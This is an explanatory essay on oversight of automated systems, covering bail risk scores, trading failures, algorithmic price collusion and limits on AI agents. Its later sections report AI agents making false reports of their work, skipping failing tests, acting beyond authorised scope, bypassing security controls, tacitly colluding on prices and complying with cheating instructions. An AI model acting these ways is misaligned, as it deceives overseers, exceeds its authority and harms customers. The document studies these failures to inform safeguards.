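If a court jails everyone with a high score, a person in Group A who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to go to jail as a similar person in Group B. This follows from the arithmetic. Let $b$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of high scorers who reoffend, and $m$ the share of reoffenders who get a low score. The share of harmless people with a high score is then

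$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

If $v$ and $m$ are the same for both groups but $b$ differs, the result must differ, unless the score never flags a harmless person or never catches a reoffender. The court could bring Group A's figure down to 10% by jailing only 15 of that group's 60 high scorers, while still jailing all 20 in Group B. It would then be treating people with the same risk differently because of their group.

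Those who want equal treatment for equal risk can point out that releasing more high-risk people from Group A would lead to more crime, possibly against their own neighbours. Those who want equal error rates can reply that harmless people in Group A shouldn't be more likely to be detained because other members of the group reoffend. They can also question the 40% figure. If police arrest people in Group A more readily for the same behaviour, the data exaggerate the difference between the groups, and leaving race out of the model won't correct it.

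Replacing the score with a judge doesn't remove the conflict, because the same arithmetic applies to any way of choosing whom to jail. But the score makes the choice easier to see and measure.

### The claim to a human decision

Even an accurate and fair system might wrong people if no human considers their case. Risk scores compare a person with the records of others "like" them, as *Precision justice* describes. The strongest objection to jailing people on that basis is that they haven't been convicted, and the state owes them a reason specific to them and a chance to answer it. A judge can listen to the answer, release someone despite the risk, and be held responsible for the decision. The European right to human intervention protects a similar interest.

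The best reply is that a right to a human decision can keep other people in jail. If following a model would let judges jail even 10% fewer people with no more crime, the people in that 10% have a serious complaint too. Judges also generalise from people they have seen before, and the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were influenced by a crime committed by someone unconnected to the defendant. A human decision doesn't guarantee a hearing either. The Utah judges worked from paper files, which included a police officer's account of the arrest but nothing from the defendant or a lawyer.

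The argument for a human decision is much stronger when the result is jail than when it is release. A court could therefore release low-risk defendants automatically and require a real hearing before it detained anyone, much as New Zealand's injury insurer automates only approvals. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, its recommendation was release 64% of the time, and she agreed in 85% of those cases. Automatic release would have changed the decision for only about 9% of all defendants there, but for more than half in Utah. In either place, police or prosecutors would need a way to ask for a hearing when they knew of a danger that the score left out, such as a threat against a witness.

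Child-protection screening has no equivalent safe default. Closing a call spares the parents an investigation but may leave a child in danger, and the child is unlikely to appeal. Investigating every doubtful call would burden many families and take staff away from the children who most need them. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse, whatever the score. For the remaining calls, the caller's account may matter more than anything in the records, but the Allegheny score doesn't include it.

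## Trading and pricing algorithms

Unlike a bail decision, which mostly affects the defendant and the people the defendant might harm, a decision to sell shares moves the price that every other trader responds to. Thousands of reasonable orders can therefore add up to a crash. Similarly, two shops can each use sensible pricing software and end up overcharging all their customers.

### Why nobody approves each order

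A card payment has to go through while the customer stands at the till, and a price on a stock exchange may be gone in a fraction of a second. The number of decisions is also very large. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) found that in one American market on a single day, 16 high-frequency trading accounts together traded more than 1.4 million contracts, an average of nearly four a second for each account during the main session.

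Most of these decisions also involve little money. Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour and takes 30 seconds to check an order. Each check then costs about 33 cents. If a wrong order loses $10 on average, then under Chow's rule the system should escalate only orders with more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong, and the chance for ordinary orders is far lower.

But Chow's rule treats each order separately. A faulty program can send millions of orders in the 50 minutes a clerk needs to check 100.

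### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

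The program was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't retest the old code, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

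In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own.

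Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

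Knight did have controls, but none of them could stop the router.

| Risk | What Knight had | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router | A comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Bad prices | A cap 9.5% away from the market price | Cover for orders received before the opening, including the 212 |
| A large position in one account | A $2 million limit | An automatic block on further orders |
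| Too much risk for the whole firm | Position limits for some trading groups | A firm-wide capital limit that blocked orders |
| Slow detection | A screen for staff to watch | Automatic alerts, and the limits themselves on the screen |

The $2 million limit applied to the account where the unwanted shares collected. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have cost Knight very little, even if nobody had understood the fault until the afternoon. The price cap could not have limited the total, even if it had covered these orders, because it applied to each order separately. Boeing's original limit on MCAS had the same weakness, since it applied to each activation separately.

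A rule requiring brokers to have such limits was already in force. Knight's reviewers had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight changed only the system involved and did not carry out a wider review. The firm paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was nearly 40 times larger than the penalty and was presumably the stronger lesson for other brokers.

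### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight Capital's loss in 2012 started with one broken program, but the 2010 flash crash did not require a software fault. The crash therefore also differs from a software error shared by a fleet of driverless taxis.

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Share prices had already been falling that day amid worries about Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its other investments.

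The company used an algorithm that was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Volume is normally a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, but high-frequency traders can raise it without any new demand. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how these traders bought contracts from the sellers, soon sold them again, and passed them rapidly among themselves like a "hot potato". If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 20,000, the algorithm sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy.

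Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the E-mini fell by about 5%, and then by another 1.3% in the last seconds before trading paused. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, which triggered an automatic five-second pause at the Chicago exchange. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The pause is meant to prevent an avalanche of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Prices began to rise about five seconds after trading resumed, and by 3:06 the E-mini had regained almost all its losses since 2:32.

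Prices of individual shares were still unstable. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, more than three minutes after the pause in Chicago, and was back near $40 a minute later. Some traders had left standing offers to buy at a penny, never expecting anyone to accept them. Automated sell orders reached those offers after every serious buyer had withdrawn.

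According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders followed the same strategy during the 2010 Flash Crash as on the three days before. Someone who had tested their programs earlier that week would have found nothing wrong.

### What caused it

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed the weight the official report gave to the large sale. It said the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling while the market was rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes a similar defence from Waddell & Reed.

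The 5% figure can understate the fund's effect, because the total includes all the contracts that fast traders passed to each other. Kirilenko and colleagues separately counted accounts that mostly bought or mostly sold that day. During the 13-minute fall, net sales by the sellers were about 80,000 contracts and net purchases by the buyers were about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. By CME Group's figures, the fund could have sold up to about 37,000 contracts during the fall, enough to account for the gap, though it was far from the only seller.

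In 2015 the American government also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao. It alleged that he had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, to push prices down. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that doesn't show that he caused the crash. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined every order in the market to the millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that he did. His orders were at prices well away from the current one, and such orders had almost no effect on later prices. The paper also found that the regulators' explanation fitted the data.

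Another explanation is that traders stopped buying shares on one exchange to sell on another. This trading normally keeps prices in line and brings in buyers from elsewhere when one exchange runs short of them. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* gives what it calls suggestive evidence for this explanation. According to INSEAD Knowledge's account of the research, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. This is compatible with the official account, since a large sale pushes prices down further in a market that has lost its outside buyers.

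The five-second pause might not deserve the credit CME Group gives it for the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades were arriving later and later as prices fell. These reports began to be labeled as late at almost the same time as the recovery started, so traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Nobody can test whether prices would have recovered that afternoon without the pause.

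### When an exchange should stop

Soon after the crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with exchanges to pause trading in an individual share when its price moved too far. Regulators later replaced the first version of these pauses, and since 2013 American share trading has had two kinds of halt.

| Trigger | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
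| It falls 13% | Another 15-minute stop, on the same terms |
| It falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| One share stays at the edge of its permitted price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |

The price band for each stock moves with its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limits are 5% above and below that average during most of the day, so a trade in Accenture at one cent could no longer happen while the bands are in force.

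The evidence that halts calm a market is mixed. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt stopped trading on four days, and the index did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. That is encouraging, but it might not have fallen that far without the halts either. On one morning in August 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds more than a thousand times. Some of these pauses probably added to the confusion, because a fund is hard to price when trading in the shares it holds keeps stopping.

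China had the worst experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day when the fall reached 7%. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had a reason to hurry before the second. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

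Trading halts are still a better fallback than most automated systems have. A share can usually go untraded for five minutes without much harm, whereas a fighter jet, for example, can't stop in mid-air. A halt is useful only if somebody has the time, money and information to buy when it ends. Limits on the orders a single firm can send are easier to defend, because they work whether or not other traders behave sensibly.

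### How two sellers can keep prices high

People notice a crash within minutes, but they may never recognize it as a failure when prices stay a little too high. Suppose two online sellers offer the same item to 100 customers a day, and each item costs the seller $6. The customers all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table gives each seller's daily profit.

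| | B charges $10 | B charges $9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A charges $10 | A earns $200, B earns $200 | A earns $0, B earns $300 |
| A charges $9 | A earns $300, B earns $0 | A earns $150, B earns $150 |

If the two sellers competed only once, each would earn more by charging $9 whatever the other did, so both would earn $150. When they compete every day, the threat of retaliation can keep the price at $10. Suppose each seller responds to a price cut by charging $9 for the next three days before returning to $10. A seller who undercuts gains $100 on the first day but loses $50 on each of the next three, for a net loss of $50. If neither undercuts, customers together spend $100 a day more than they would at $9.

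Human sellers who agreed on this plan would be breaking the law in most countries. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that software could arrive at something similar without an agreement. They put simple learning programs in a simulated market, where each one saw the latest prices and had no way to communicate. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the long-term profit from charging price $p$ after the recent prices $s$. After each round, the program updates the estimate:

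$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new set of recent prices, $\alpha$ is the weight given to the latest result and $\delta$ is the weight given to the future. The programs first tried many prices at random, then gradually settled on those with the highest estimates. The formula does not include the rival's profit or any instruction to cooperate.

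The programs' prices consistently settled above the competitive level. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually raised their prices again over the following rounds. This response is the paper's most important result, because programs that had simply failed to learn that undercutting was profitable would not have retaliated.

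### Petrol stations and slow learners

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in about 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues used the country's published petrol prices to study the software's effect. They had no list of stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as how quickly it responded to rivals. Profit margins rose after stations seemed to have adopted the software, but only at those with competitors nearby. In areas with just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

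Better demand forecasts don't easily explain that pattern, because they should help a lone station too. But the researchers had to infer who used the software and couldn't see how it worked, so the study is better evidence of reduced competition than of programs learning to punish each other.

A fixed rule to match a rival's price may be enough to keep prices high, without any learning. If B's software matches any price cut within minutes, A earns only about $150 by undercutting, not $300, and might as well leave its price at $10.

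The main criticism of the pricing simulations is that the programs learn too slowly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning often needs long training and that competitors may be able to exploit it. A program that needs 100,000 rounds and changes its price every hour would take more than 11 years to train. A company could train the program in a simulation first, but the strategy it learned there might not work against real rivals.

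Slow learning can still harm customers, though, because programs can also be slow to learn to compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven common learning methods against each other in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. When neither program learned from its rival's price, markets took a median of 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, and customers overpay in the meantime.

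The same experiment shows that testing a pricing program against a copy of itself is not enough to predict how it will price against other programs. On a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed, a method called UCB, which favours prices it has tried less often, stayed at 0.93 against a copy of itself, but prices became competitive when it faced five of the other six methods. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, priced competitively against itself, as did a method that picks the best reply to the rival's recent prices. But when Bichler and colleagues paired these two methods, the price was still at 0.46 after 10 million rounds.

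### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need long training for each market, because a seller can describe the task in ordinary words. Fish and colleagues ran the first experiment with them and found that they too could keep prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market without communicating directly, each specialising in different goods.

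Bichler and colleagues found that whether two sellers using the model keep prices high depends heavily on how each company connects it to the market. When the model received a full list of recent prices, including the rival's, and chose one price every round, both sellers kept prices high, even though either could have won every customer by undercutting the other. When the model instead received a summary of its own profits and set the probability of charging each price every 25 rounds, the two sellers moved towards competitive prices.

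Mixing sellers with different arrangements could produce a more complicated pattern, in which one seller set a high price and the other learned to charge somewhat less and take the customers. The first seller occasionally cut its price briefly to win some back, but neither had to lower its price to cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority can't judge such a seller from its instructions and underlying model alone.

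These are still simple markets, usually with two sellers and no real customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real companies have different models, instructions and information. These differences may well make high prices harder to sustain. But the mixed markets show that an authority can't rely on variety to keep prices down, and many small sellers may buy the same software anyway.

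Testing every combination isn't practical either. Seven programs make 28 possible pairs, counting each program against itself, which was few enough for Bichler and colleagues to test them all. But twenty programs in a market with five sellers make 42,504 combinations, and an update to one program changes thousands of them. Tests on single systems therefore can't establish that a market of them is safe, and the same problem will arise with AI agents that do more than set prices. Regulators also have to watch the market itself. In share trading, they have price bands and halts, which work even when no one knows which program is at fault. Pricing has no equivalent, because nothing signals a problem when everyone pays $10 instead of $9, and the sellers who could report it profit from it.

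## AI agents with open-ended tasks

A pricing program only chooses a number, so a company can limit how high or low that number goes. An AI agent works towards a goal stated in ordinary language and chooses its own steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. An agent told to sort out a customer's complaint might refund the money, send a replacement, change the delivery address or promise something the shop doesn't offer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions such a system might take, so tests before launch can't cover them all. The retinal software needed limits on which patients and photographs it could assess, but an agent needs limits on its actions as well.

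### How small errors add up

An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps to finish a task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ steps without an error is $p^n$. For 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

If a task takes 100 steps and any error makes it fail, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would fail nearly two-thirds of the time, assuming errors are independent. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to be right about 99.99% of the time at each step.

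Real agents can do better than this if they notice their mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an error behind, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. The success rate can also be higher when errors share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads the goal in one task out of 100, gets every step of that task wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but 99% of its tasks succeed.

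METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures reliability over whole tasks. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

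The horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR has since revised its method, so the figures have changed. If the system had failed at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The 27-minute estimate suggests that it failed at some short tasks while completing some very long ones, so the length of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon doubles about every four months. But an agent with 80% reliability still fails one task in five, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear scoring, which makes them tidier than most office work.

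### Three proposals for limiting an agent

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes giving an agent more freedom when its work is easier to verify and undo. It recommends splitting a task until a test or a qualified reviewer can check each part's result. A new agent would face strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction, and gain freedom as its record improved. The paper notes that an agent could earn a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

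Agents can also pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the access needed for the part of the work it hands over. At certain points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person who assigned the task for new authority. Software can't pay damages, so in practice a company would have to take on that liability.

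Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action $a$ is inside the envelope $D$ only if it meets four conditions:

$$D = \{a : \text{task}(a) \wedge \text{evidence}(a) \wedge \text{method}(a) \wedge \text{authority}(a)\}.$$

An AI agent must be doing the right task, using acceptable information, following a permitted method and acting within its authority. It acts when a case is within these limits, asks when a case is at the edge, and stops or passes the case to a person when it is outside them. For example, an AI travel agent may place a hold on a new flight if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200.

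The agent often can't be certain that an action meets all four conditions, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for more serious actions. This rule is demanding because an agent that is 95% sure of each condition is only 81% sure of all four, if the conditions are independent. They also show that checking each action separately isn't enough. For example, a company may let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

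Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort an agent's actions into three tiers. Their hospital agent may read a patient's chart by itself, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. They say that before sorting actions, a team must explain why it needs an agent and set a target, such as cutting discharge delays by 20% over 90 patient episodes. They reject an agent for checking programmers' code against style rules because a simpler AI tool would do.

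All three proposals are still designs. Armesto and Kolb describe theirs as conceptual, Arora and colleagues consulted two practitioners but haven't tried their design on a real system, and Tomašev and colleagues offer theirs as a basis for future protocols. Some of the ideas in these proposals are much better established. Businesses already separate drafting a payment from approving it, and the theory of limiting a delegate's discretion is decades old.

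### An agent that handles refunds

A hypothetical online shop could combine these ideas as follows.

| Situation | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $50, the courier confirms that the parcel is lost, and the money goes back to the original card | Pay the refund |
| $50 to $200, or the customer and the courier disagree | Prepare the refund and ask a member of staff |
| More than $200, or the customer wants the money in a different account | Pass the case to staff |
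| The claim looks invalid | Pass the case to staff, who alone can refuse it |
| Anything else, such as changing a password or deleting an order | Nothing, because its access doesn't allow it |

The last row covers actions the designers never thought of. The shop can't predict everything an agent might do, but it can list the permitted actions and block the rest. This works only if the payment system enforces the limits. An instruction to the agent is weaker, because the agent may misread it or a customer may trick the agent into ignoring it.

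The dollar limits can come from Chow's rule. If having an employee review a claim costs $6, the agent should pay a $40 refund without review only when the chance of error is below 15%. For a $200 refund, the chance must be below 3%.

Besides a limit on each refund, the shop needs a limit per customer, because a customer could split a $180 claim into four claims of $45. It also needs a limit on total automatic refunds. If a fault made the agent approve all 2,000 claims it receives in a day, at an average of $40, the shop would lose up to $80,000. If the payment system stopped automatic refunds after $5,000, the shop would lose at most that amount, and staff would handle the remaining claims more slowly. Knight Capital had no such limit on its total trading.

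Some permissions are hard to limit in this way. An agent that can write to customers can promise them money even if it can't pay them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds. The shop could allow only approved wording in messages about money.

The simplest refunds may not need an agent's judgment. An ordinary program can compare the amount with $50 and check the courier's record. The agent is useful for interpreting customers' messages, so the shop could use it for that and leave the payment decision to fixed rules.

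### Translating Bun in 11 days

Software is a good test of how far delegation can go, because automated tests can check much of the work and a team can restore the previous version. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) says the translation took 11 days and would have taken a small team of engineers a year. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model, so he isn't a neutral source.

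Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, one agent translated each file and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. About two minutes in, the agents began disrupting each other's work with commands that affected the files they shared. He banned those commands and resumed.

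At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far too many for a person to check. Sumner left the individual lines to the agents and supervised the work by watching for recurring faults and changing the process that produced them.

Bun's own tests made this possible. They contain about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the team could run them on both versions. The old program served as a reference standard, which most open-ended tasks lack.

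But the tests couldn't show that the new version was free of faults. The old version had gone through the same tests and still contained many memory errors, some of which crashed programs. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler automatically rejects many of these errors, but it doesn't catch them all. One reviewing agent found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. The tests also can't show whether engineers can maintain a million lines of code that no person wrote.

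In June, a proposed change on GitHub (2026) listed about 495 corrections to the translated code and left 101 places marked for later because changing them in bulk was too risky. The Rust version came out on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026), and *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues two weeks later. Large software releases often need such repairs, so the 202 fixes don't show how many faults the translation introduced.

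Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Sumner said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust version of Bun since June. The programmer Willison (2026) supported this in July when he confirmed that his copy of Claude Code ran on an unreleased version of Bun. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reports that the Rust version handled situations where the old one had leaked memory or failed to reconnect.

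Sumner could also have abandoned the experiment with little loss. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a critical blog post, quotes him as saying on 5 May that all the code would very probably be thrown away, and reports that the team adopted it nine days later. Until then, a failure would mainly have wasted computing time and a few days of his attention. Once other companies depend on the code, a fault could destroy data that going back to the old version can't recover.

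### What users say goes wrong

Most people who use agents can't run a million checks on their work or watch them for 11 days. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 types.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
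| --- | --- |
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions that it hadn't taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |

These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences and most of the posts come from programming communities. The posts do show that passing tests can be misleading. When one user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, it marked them to be skipped.

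Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of the failures. The types they rated as more serious tended to be the ones they thought were harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control was among the most serious, averaging about 4.2 out of 5. Only 14 to 17 users rated each type, and the study didn't test whether they would have missed the failures in practice. If the pattern holds, user complaints will mostly reveal the less serious problems. One participant now checks the record of changed files instead of trusting the agent's summary.

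AI companies have had serious failures of this kind too. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope, and some of their actions affected other organisations. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. These companies know their systems better than most customers will, so customers have a strong reason to enforce limits outside the agent.

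Being able to stop an agent is only a partial safeguard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to undo an agent's work may fail when its actions are irreversible.

### Approving what nobody has read

An alternative is to have the agent ask a person before each important step. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes people worse at oversight. They apply Bainbridge's argument about bored, out-of-practice operators, and add that users approve so many requests that they stop reading them.

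If an agent asks for approval 20 times per task and an employee supervises 50 tasks a day, the 1,000 approvals take nearly three hours at ten seconds each, and ten seconds is rarely enough to examine a difficult step. One remedy Mitchell and colleagues suggest is for the agent to finish a section of work and present all its changes together. The employee can then see how the changes fit together and spend several minutes on them. This suits drafts and code better than payments, because the employee has to see the work before it takes effect.

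They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train later models on them, tired users may teach those models to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. This is plausible, but they present it as a possible failure, not one they have measured.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating staff, having people regularly do the work without AI, and testing reviewers with planted errors, as in the catch trials described earlier. They acknowledge that such tests can turn into workplace surveillance.

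Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns information for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but much of their evidence comes from users' own accounts and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it doesn't establish how quickly supervisors of agents lose their skills. The case against constant approval is already strong without a claim about the speed of skill loss.

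### Asking a machine to cheat

Limits on an agent can also protect against the person who gives it instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. The 597 American participants saw ten dice rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports in one of three ways.

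| Who reported, and how | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial that the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional and gave almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. The dial may exaggerate the effect, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

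In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines. Across the dice task and a later tax task, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the dice task and 60% in the tax task.

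Cheating in the tax task also deprived the Red Cross of money, because it received the 35% tax on participants' earnings. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. This small gap could matter across a whole tax system.

The researchers tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. In the dice task, a general reminder about honesty had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. Such bans are hard to rely on for open-ended work, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and prohibit it.

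The dice task paid at most 60 cents, and the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much older than those in use now. Newer models may refuse instructions more often. The findings about people are less likely to become outdated, and they matter for how a company instructs its agents. A manager who tells a refund agent to keep costs down may get wrongful refusals without asking for them. With written conditions for each refund, the manager would have to state openly any choice to refuse refunds wrongly, and an agent without the power to refuse claims couldn't carry out that choice.
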